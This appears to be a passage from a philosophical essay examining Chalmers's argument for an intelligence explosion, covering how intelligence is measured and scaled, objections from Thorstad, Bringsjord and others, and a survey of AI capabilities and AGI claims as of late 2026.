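Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent performs, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks. His definition also accounts for how far the tasks differ from anything the system has met before. He measures efficiency because developers can produce skill without intelligence, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the intelligence is the engineer's. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this with schools, where people are more likely to call a student gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts.

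The two approaches can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system becomes a competent programmer after a hundred examples, and another becomes a superb one after a hundred million. The second performs better, but the first learns more efficiently, so a machine could be AI+ by one definition and not by the other. Performance seems to matter more for Good's argument, because a machine that designs better machines advances the explosion however much data it was trained on. But efficiency could become important later if each generation faces new design problems with few examples to learn from.

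Chollet's definition is also hard to test. His ARC benchmarks consist of abstract puzzles that most humans find easy and that are hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure an aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. It also warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. Ord points out that even if people agreed on whether to measure capability or capability per unit of input, they would still have to agree on how much each kind of capability should count.

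These definitions also answer Dennett's charge of human-centredness differently. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid the problem by basing their measure on computation in general, but the choice of reference machine can still reflect their own preferences. Chollet accepts the charge. He thinks that aiming for universal intelligence is unsound, that people must first choose a range of tasks, and that the value of one range over another is entirely subjective.

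Chalmers's reply, that a human-centred measure at least captures something people care about, fits with Chollet's position. Chalmers adds that the argument might still work with a less human-centred measure, and that Dennett gives no reason to reject any of the premises. The last point is weaker than it looks, since Chalmers says that AI+ and AI++ make sense only if systems differ in something that can be compared. Someone who doubts that there is a suitable measure can object that a premise has no definite meaning, without calling it false.

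A measure can also avoid human bias but be too coarse to be useful. In the symposium, Bringsjord ranked systems by the class of problems they can compute in principle. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same class.

### What the numbers mean

If everyone agreed on a ranking, and five generations of machines scored 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, growth would be exponential because the scores double each time. Replacing each score with its logarithm to base 2, which is the number of twos multiplied together to make it, gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so growth is linear. A third scale, 1 minus 1 divided by the original score, gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, so growth slows down and the scores never reach 1. All three scales put the same machines in the same order.

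Universal intelligence resembles the third scale in having a ceiling, because no agent's score can reach 1. If the most intelligent human scored 0.6, no machine could be twice as intelligent, whatever it could do. IQ scores are limited in a different way, because they measure where a person stands among other people, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

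Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore allows only measures that fit well enough with people's intuitive judgements of intelligence. This rules out scales on which superintelligence would be a trivial improvement. It doesn't determine a rate of growth, because people can judge intuitively that Einstein was much more intelligent than a mouse, but not how many times more intelligent.

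Some claims about growth remain true after rescaling. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has singular growth, meaning that it grows to infinity by a finite date, so does the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense, so taking logarithms can't create or remove a singularity, but it can turn growth that is faster than exponential into growth that isn't.

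Ord gives an example of how misleading the difference between measures with and without ceilings can be. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, while the share of tasks it gets right only rises to 100%. Ord sees a similar issue with the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which measures how long the tasks an AI system can complete would take a human. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

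### Chess ratings and Thorstad's argument

The Elo rating system used in chess makes the difference between linear and exponential growth easy to calculate. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. In general, a lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to one.

Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, where the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. If a chess program gains 50 Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against an opponent who stays the same grow exponentially, by about a third every year, because 10^(50/400) is about 1.33. After eight years it has gained 400 points, and its odds are ten times what they were. He thinks it is unclear whether chess programs are best described as improving linearly or exponentially.

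Percentages of Elo ratings are also meaningless, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. In 2021 the best chess program was rated 3547, which is 23% higher than the highest rating any human had reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The difference of 665 points is meaningful, because it corresponds to odds of about 46 to one in the program's favor.

These details matter for an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but questions whether it could grow as fast as an explosion requires. One of his five reasons is that, on almost any measure, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. He relies on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which estimated what computing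 power contributed to five tasks.

| Task | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing power | Limits of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | None, but it is a logarithm of odds |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | None, but it is a logarithm of odds |
| Weather, three days ahead | Average error in temperature | One-third of a degree Fahrenheit less | Error can't fall below zero |
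| Protein folding | Match with the real structure | 6.7 points | 0 to 100 |
| Oil exploration by BP | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 0 to 100% |

Growth in chess and Go performance looks linear because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Between 1957 and 2019, chess programs used about 38% more computing power each year and gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, which multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by 1.24. Measured by these odds, performance grew exponentially along with computing power.

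Thorstad is still right that the returns were less than proportional. Ten times the computing power made a chess program only about four times as strong. But he also says that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, but not for less-than-proportional returns in general. At the rate for chess, doubling the computing power every year would make programs about 52% stronger every year, which is slower than the doubling but still exponential.

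The other three measures have limits, so none of them could show sustained exponential growth, however intelligent the system. A protein-folding program that improved from 90 to 99 out of 100 would have removed nine-tenths of its remaining error but gained only nine points. The evidence for two of the tasks is also thin, with five data points for protein folding and a single company for oil. The weather result is harder to dismiss because it is measured in degrees, which people who use forecasts care about. The average error of a three-day forecast fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, a modest return on an enormous increase in computing power. But part of the difficulty may lie in the weather itself, which small disturbances can change greatly.

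Thorstad's evidence leaves another gap in his argument, because an explosion could also come from better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess performance but only 49% in Go. They also cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors.

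Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and says they haven't provided a plausible one. Strength at chess shows such growth, and Ord reports that METR's time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years. But such measures are easy to find, because anyone can turn linear growth into exponential growth by changing the scale. Both Thorstad and defenders of the intelligence explosion would need to explain why the scale they use is the relevant one.

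Thorstad's other example is hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He says that anyone who makes such a claim must identify a kind of intelligence that really has increased that much, and explain why increases in it would have the effects that the argument requires, such as a proportional improvement in designing AI.

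Chess meets the first demand. The best programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year for 62 years, which multiplied their strength, measured as odds, by about 670,000. That number sounds absurd only if it refers to intelligence in general, for which nobody has a scale with meaningful ratios. The second demand is harder to meet, because getting stronger at chess did not make the programs any better at designing other programs. The example is also a weak objection to Chalmers, who doesn't claim that intelligence is proportional to hardware.

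### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Because many people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that replaces it with two capacities, G and H. G helps systems create further systems with more G, and H is a capacity that people care about. For example, G could be programming ability and H could be scientific ability.

Chalmers represents each capacity by a positive number for every system. He then defines G′ as the highest level of G that a system is able to create. If G is programming ability, G′ is the programming ability of the best programmer that the system could build. The argument uses two kinds of connection between capacities:

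- G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever one system has more G than another, it has at least proportionately more G′. A system that is twice as good at programming can build programmers at least twice as good as the other system can.
- G loosely tracks H if every level of H, however high, is guaranteed by some high enough level of G. Scientific ability may rise much more slowly than programming ability, as long as it never levels off.

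G is self-amplifying if humans can create a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in the line of systems that follows. The proof is then short:

1. Humans create a first system, AI₁, whose programming ability is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1.
2. By strict tracking, the best programmer that AI₁ can build is at least δ times as good as the best that humans can build.
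3. The best that humans can build is at least as good as AI₁, since they built AI₁. So AI₁ can build a system, AI₂, that is at least δ times as good as itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later system. After n generations, programming ability is at least δ multiplied by itself n times, relative to the human level.
5. Absent defeaters, every system builds what it can, so programming ability passes every finite level. By loose tracking, scientific ability does too.

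If each generation is 10% better at programming than the last, programming ability will have increased a hundredfold after 49 generations. If a hundredfold increase in scientific ability requires a thousandfold increase in programming ability, that takes 73 generations. Chalmers points out that G needs to be self-amplifying only for that many generations, and only within one type of system.

The proof is valid, so the dispute is about its premises, especially strict tracking. Strict tracking corresponds to what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

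Replacing intelligence with programming ability makes ranking easier, because it is clearer what counts as being a better programmer. But strict tracking compares ratios, so it still matters what the numbers mean. Suppose three systems score 10, 100 and 1,000 for programming, and the best system each can build scores ten times as high as its builder. Strict tracking holds. On a logarithmic scale, the three systems score 1, 2 and 3, and the best systems they can build score 2, 3 and 4. The second system now scores twice as high as the first, but the best system it can build scores only one and a half times as high as the best the first can build, so strict tracking fails even though the systems have not changed.

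The conclusion depends less on the choice of scale than the premise does, because programming ability grows without limit on both scales. Programming also gives more reason to prefer one scale than intelligence in general does, since it has some natural units, such as the time a system takes to write a given program.

### When one ability grows without another

The second premise, that G loosely tracks H, can fail even if the first is true. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. Programming ability might explode while scientific ability rose for a while and then stopped. For example, loose tracking would fail if scientific ability approached a ceiling of 50 on some scale, because no amount of programming ability would bring it to 60.

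Ord describes one way this could happen. Much recent progress in AI has come from training systems on tasks, such as many programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer and reward the system for getting it right. It is harder to check automatically whether a scientific question is worth asking or an explanation is good, and performance may level off where such checks aren't available. Ord therefore thinks that even a completed singularity in computational efficiency might not produce a system more capable than humans at everything.

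Chalmers says people care about an intelligence explosion because of particular capacities, such as the ability to do science or bring about world peace. In his view, most of these aren't self-amplifying, so they will explode only if they are connected to a capacity that is. He finds such a connection more plausible for science than for happiness. The correlations between human abilities don't settle which capacities are connected, because those correlations may not hold in machines.

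Chalmers has two replies to the obstacle. First, the correlation doesn't have to hold in every possible system. Programming and scientific ability only need to rise together in one type of system that humans can build, provided that later systems continue to be of that type. Second, G could track the capacity to create systems with H, rather than H itself. An extremely good programmer that was a poor scientist might still be able to write a separate program that was a good scientist. In the same way, Chalmers suggests, a line of designers that were not happy themselves might create happy systems as offshoots.

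The second reply makes the obstacle less likely but doesn't remove it. To build a good scientist, a programmer has to judge science well enough to know whether a new version is an improvement. If difficulty judging science limits the programmer's own scientific ability, it could also limit the programs it writes. Chalmers leaves open how strongly capacities are correlated, though he suspects that enough of them are connected for any explosion to be an interesting one.

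## From today's AI to above-human intelligence

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise, the claim that there will be human-level AI before long. In both, he treats human intelligence as proof that human-level AI is possible, and neither depends on how engineers were building AI when he wrote.

### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of its behaviour. The argument runs:

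1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long).
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be one, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. He supports step 2 with the steady progress of biology and the claim that a computer can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy. Step 3 is almost true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour.

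The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match a human mind. He relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas thought that a human could still see that the statement was true. The physicist Roger Penrose also denies that the brain works by algorithms, and suggests that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

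Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but his reply doesn't depend on their failing. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism. If it uses special quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too, and the device would still be artificial. This reply defends the premise, but it doesn't apply to the AI that people actually build, which runs on ordinary computers and, if Penrose is right, will always lack something. The success of these systems at proving theorems doesn't refute him, since he doesn't deny that an algorithm can find proofs within a formal system.

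The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the brain doesn't work by applying rules to symbols, but he allowed that it might work by other mechanical processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units. Today's neural networks work that way, so his objection hardly applies to them.

Searle and Block's objection would apply to step 3 if intelligence were not defined by behaviour. The argument would face a more serious problem if a nonphysical mind affected behaviour and nobody could emulate it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this form, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

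Several commentators in the 2012 symposium thought an emulation would leave out something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, and the cybernetician Francis Heylighen stressed the brain's dependence on its body and surroundings. Chalmers answered that engineers could put the system in a robot body or simulate its surroundings along with the brain. This would take more computing power but would not otherwise change the argument.

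The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted step 2. In Awret's summary, he held that nobody can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers replied with a timetable based on what he admitted were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections very well, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third century for the body and its environment.

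Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a later version of the complexity objection, arguing that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they establish only a practical impossibility, given current mathematics. But a practical impossibility could still undermine step 2, which is a practical claim with a deadline. A better answer is that an emulation needn't be perfect, because it can behave about as intelligently as a person without doing what any particular person would have done.

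### The evolutionary argument

The other argument starts from how human intelligence arose:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, then we can produce human-level AI (before long).
3. So there will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers expects intelligent designers to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did, because evolution has no foresight. But evolution might have needed extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, imagine that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose on most planets. Because of this observation selection effect, we would see that evolution succeeded here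 however rare success is.

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms.

- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred is after tails.
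- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and finding yourself in the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we can't infer from the fact that we evolved whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, since every evolved observer would find that it had evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds that intelligence evolves easily rise by a factor of up to 10^1000, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this. But a factor that large would overwhelm almost any evidence from biology, which makes it a strange basis for a forecast. The biological evidence matters more for people who use only the self-sampling assumption.

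The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us, and so did crows and elephants in their own ways. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own line, so these other cases suggest that the path from simple nervous systems to complex learning isn't extremely hard. They are weaker evidence about the path from there to human intelligence, which no other living animal has completed, and about nervous systems themselves, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once.

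The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, which is close to the whole period in which the planet can support life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and so depends on one or more "hard steps" that few planets complete in time.

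But Carter's model also limits the number of hard steps. Hanson compares them to locks that a burglar must pick by trial and error within an hour. Among the few burglars who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth has roughly 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, which suggests about five hard steps. With seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

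Biologists and geologists have since questioned whether there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that the Earth's surface was unsuitable for complex life, and then for humans, until late in its history. Humans would have appeared late because they had to wait for the right environment. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. If they are right, though, the long delay isn't evidence that intelligence is hard to design, because an engineer doesn't have to wait for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere.

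Even if evolution did not need luck, repeating it on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons at any one time. At 1,000 calculations a second for each neuron, simulating a billion years of them in a single year would take 10^37 calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. A century of progress at the rate they assumed would make supercomputers about 10^15 times faster, which is still a million times too slow. A clever designer could avoid most of evolution's inefficiency, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether that would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

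Chalmers responded by relying mainly on the emulation argument and treating the evolutionary argument as secondary. AI developers have instead trained neural networks, using far less computation than replaying evolution would need and without copying anyone's brain. Both arguments still support the claim that human-level AI is possible, but the case that it will come soon now rests mostly on what the trained systems can do.

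### Extendible methods

The extension premise says that human-level AI will soon lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers argues for it like this:

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produced it, we will soon have the capacity to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI+ (absent defeaters).

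A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because, as Chalmers points out, having better sex doesn't lead to more intelligent babies.

Plain brain emulation isn't extendible either. Once an emulation of an ordinary person works, making it more accurate only makes it more like that person. Emulations might still help if researchers ran many copies, altered them, or used them to find out how thinking works, but then some other method would be producing the extra intelligence.

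The builders of a machine learning system can improve the learning procedure, train for longer or supply better data without having to specify the finished system. Chalmers therefore expected that a learning method good enough to reach the human level would soon go beyond it.

Chalmers says that steps 2 and 3 follow immediately from the definition of "extendible". Step 3 doesn't quite follow, because the definition guarantees only that extending the method yields more intelligent systems, and step 3 needs the method to keep working up to the level of the most intelligent human. When McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers replied that the step to AI+ requires only a small, finite extension. Whether that extension is small depends on how widely people differ in intelligence, which depends on how intelligence is measured.

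An opponent could also argue that nothing can be more intelligent than humans, or that humans can create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit were exactly at the human level.

A more specific worry is that language models may only be able to imitate the human writing they learn from. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman writes that texts record ideas after someone has put them into words and leave out the act of imagination that produced them (Klainerman, 2026). But developers also reward systems for solving problems, and a system trained this way can find solutions that nobody has written down. AlphaZero, one of Klainerman's own examples, became far better than people at chess and Go by playing against itself.

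### Bringsjord's classes of machine

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord ranked machines by what they can compute in principle, and used this ranking to argue that no amount of extension would be enough. Ordinary computers are all in one class, Turing-level machines. A machine in a higher class could solve problems that no ordinary computer can solve even with unlimited time and memory, such as deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running.

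His main argument is that superintelligence would have to belong to the higher class. A Turing-level machine can never create a machine of that class, so a series of machines that begins with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. He also argued that humans belong to the higher class and AI doesn't, in which case AI can't even reach the human level.

Chalmers replied that intelligence in the ordinary sense varies enormously within a single class, and that Bringsjord gives no reason to think any human is near the top of the Turing-level class. There could be plenty of room for AI+ and superintelligence within that class. Progress since then fits this reply. A computer that loses at chess and one that beats the world champion are both Turing-level machines, and so are all the language models of the past decade.

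Chalmers also questions the claim that a Turing-level machine could never build a machine above that level. Computability theory rules this out only for a machine limited to its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, a robot might assemble them into a new machine, much as a person could. The same reply applies to the claim about humans, because if human brains exploit such processes, engineers could try to exploit them too. Bringsjord would therefore need to show that nature contains such processes and explain why only biology can use them.

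### How far AI had come by December 2026

AI has most clearly surpassed the best humans in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran separate checks and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that two independently written proof checkers accepted all of it.

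The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was joint work by Levent Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof shows that Claude contributed something no mathematician had supplied in 167 years, though it doesn't show that an AI would have got there alone.

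AI predicts future events about as well as skilled professionals. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie. The score was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, a gap between the teams that could easily be due to chance.

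Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the professionals, at −12.08. But bots do very well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He changed his mind in August, when a bot was leading the Cup (De Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

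AI performance on ordinary practical work is less impressive. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures of only 41.4% for the model on AutomationBench and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Those scores leave a lot of room for improvement, but without a human score on the same tasks, they don't show that the model is worse than an ordinary person.

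Reliability is a clearer weakness. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The same article describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without evaluating them, and lost $62,000 in four months. This is only one shop, and many human shopkeepers lose money too, but an average adult can remember to pay the rent.

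AI's current level depends on how much each ability counts. An average person can't do research mathematics or match professional forecasters, so if intelligence is mainly the ability to solve hard intellectual problems, AI passed the human level some time ago and may be close to AI+. If it is mainly the ability to manage one's affairs reliably over months, AI is still below the human level.

The answer is clearer under the stricter definitions, which today's AI does not meet. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's 1998 superintelligence both need a large lead over the best humans in all or nearly all fields, and today's AI has no such lead in forecasting or everyday practical work. It also does not meet the definition of AI++, because nothing in these results suggests it has a general advantage over the best humans as large as their advantage over a mouse.

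### Claims that human-level AI has arrived

Public arguments about the path from today's AI to above-human intelligence mostly use the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, called it the start of the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test, and that there is no generally accepted test.

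OpenAI defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Kagi News, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate*, 2026). Brockman's claim is hard to reconcile with this definition, because much valuable work is physical and Astra is a computer program. Huxiu reports that when reporters asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he answered that the term had become more of a concept about the company's mission and spirit.

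Other definitions lead to different verdicts:

- Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use "AGI" for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of different tasks. Today's models satisfy this easily, unless the range has to be very wide.
- Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns. His ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This comes close to human-level learning on these games, but the test's organisers warn that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.
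- The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of general intelligence.

Critics of the AGI claim have also questioned the scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's records depend on heavily optimised prompts. The gap between the two ARC scores makes this concern reasonable, although people also do better when they can keep notes.

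Huxiu argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is evidence that it hasn't, since nobody would dispute it if it had. But people who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing no matter what AI systems do. For example, someone who thinks AGI requires a body won't change their mind because an AI proves another theorem.

Klainerman accepts that many of the recent AI proofs are correct, but denies that they show human-level intelligence. He thinks intelligence also includes judgment, the invention of new concepts, and the experience of living in a body. He contrasts two achievements in algebra. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by connecting the question to the symmetries of the solutions, and his idea changed the whole subject. Klainerman thinks AI has produced results like Abel's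 but hasn't shown that it can do what Galois did.

Under a behavioural definition, this objection is stronger about inventing fruitful concepts than about hunger and pain. We can observe whether a system invents such concepts, so a lasting failure to do so would count against its intelligence. Lacking hunger and pain would count against it only if that made it worse at something. Mathematicians disagree about how long the failure to invent concepts will last. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible.

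### Chalmers's expectations of 2010

In 2010 Chalmers thought that human-level AI before 2040 would be a surprise, and he put the probability of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half. Sixteen years later, AI has reached the human level by generous definitions but not by demanding ones. His estimate for 2100 now looks too low, and surprise at human-level AI before 2040 would be hard to justify. The remaining gaps are in things like reliability and practical judgment, and forecasting bots went from clearly behind humans to level with them in about a year.

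Not all bolder forecasters have done better. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021, and he was wrong. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2030, and Vinge's range for greater-than-human intelligence ended the same year. Kurzweil's and Vinge's forecasts looked rash to many people in 2010 but look much less so now.

Chalmers also thought that the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He doubted that programmers would write an intelligent system directly, but left open the possibility that machine learning, artificial evolution or brain emulation could produce one. Machine learning has advanced furthest of the three, which supports the extension premise because it is the kind of method he considered extendible.

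He also mentions that a system well below the human level overall could start an explosion if it were good enough at improving itself or at designing better systems. He saw no clear example of such a system in 2010, but the possibility fits today's AI, whose abilities are uneven. If such a system appeared now, it could start an explosion while people were still arguing about whether AI had reached the human level.

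## From above-human to far-above-human intelligence

The amplification premise covers the largest step in Chalmers's argument, from a machine slightly more intelligent than any human to one as far above humans as humans are above mice. Good's reasoning, which is meant to show that the machines would take this step by themselves, supports only one round of improvement. To get a second round and dozens more, Chalmers has to add an assumption about how much better each machine is at design than the machine that built it.

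### What Good's inference proves

If humans design the first above-human machine, M1, then on Good's reasoning M1 can design a better machine than any that humans can design. M1 is itself a machine that humans designed, so it can design a machine better than itself.

This is valid if "better at designing" means able to design better machines. The phrase could also mean producing the same designs faster or more cheaply, in which case M1 might only give us more copies of M1 sooner. Good's reading also assumes there is room for improvement. If humans had already built the best possible machine, nothing could surpass them at design, just as no machine can far surpass a good player at tic-tac-toe. Good assumed that human designers hadn't reached such a limit when he defined his machine as better than humans at every intellectual activity.

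It is also unclear whether "human" intelligence means that of one person or of a team. Good compares his machine with "any man however clever", but no single person designs a modern AI system. M1 could be a better designer than every member of the team that built it and still be a worse designer than the whole team. If only the whole team could have designed M1, it wouldn't follow that M1 can design something better than itself. According to Awret, Hanson thinks that anyone studying an intelligence explosion should track the abilities of groups rather than individual systems. The obvious fix is to compare the human team with a team of M1 copies. The inference then depends on how well the copies work together and how many of them the available computers can run.

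### Why a second round doesn't follow

Suppose M1 does build a better machine, M2. Chalmers writes that "by similar reasoning" M2 can build something better still. But Good's definition compares machines with humans, not with each other, so it doesn't establish that M2 can build a machine better than itself.

Suppose the most intelligent human scores 100, and the best machine humans can build, M1, scores 110. The best machine M1 can build, M2, scores 115, but the best machine M2 can build also scores 115. M2 is still better than humans at designing machines, because humans can't build one that scores above 110. This scenario satisfies Good's definition, but the explosion ends after one round.

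We can close this gap by assuming that a more intelligent machine is always a better designer. M2 can then build something better than the best that M1 could build, and so better than M2, and the same goes for every later machine. But each gain might be half the last, with scores of 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on, in which case the machines would keep improving forever without reaching 120.

### Chalmers's induction

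Chalmers rules out such a series by fixing a minimum size for each step. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, which may be human or artificial, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, the Greek letter delta. After that, a system counts as the next in the series only if the previous one created it and it is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. The argument is:

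1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁ (absent defeaters).
3. If there is an AIₙ for every number n, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++ (absent defeaters).

Line 1 is true by definition, at least if AI₁ is more intelligent than whoever built it. Line 2 depends on the proportionality thesis. If more intelligence always brings proportionately more capacity to design intelligent systems, each AIₙ can build a system at least δ more intelligent than itself, by the same reasoning as in the proof about programming ability.

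Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, notes that on this argument the first system needs to produce only a slightly more capable one for the series to reach superintelligence. This is right only because, under the thesis, the later steps don't get smaller. Chalmers calls the thesis the argument's "most crucial assumption". In his 2012 reply, he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it, since he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it.

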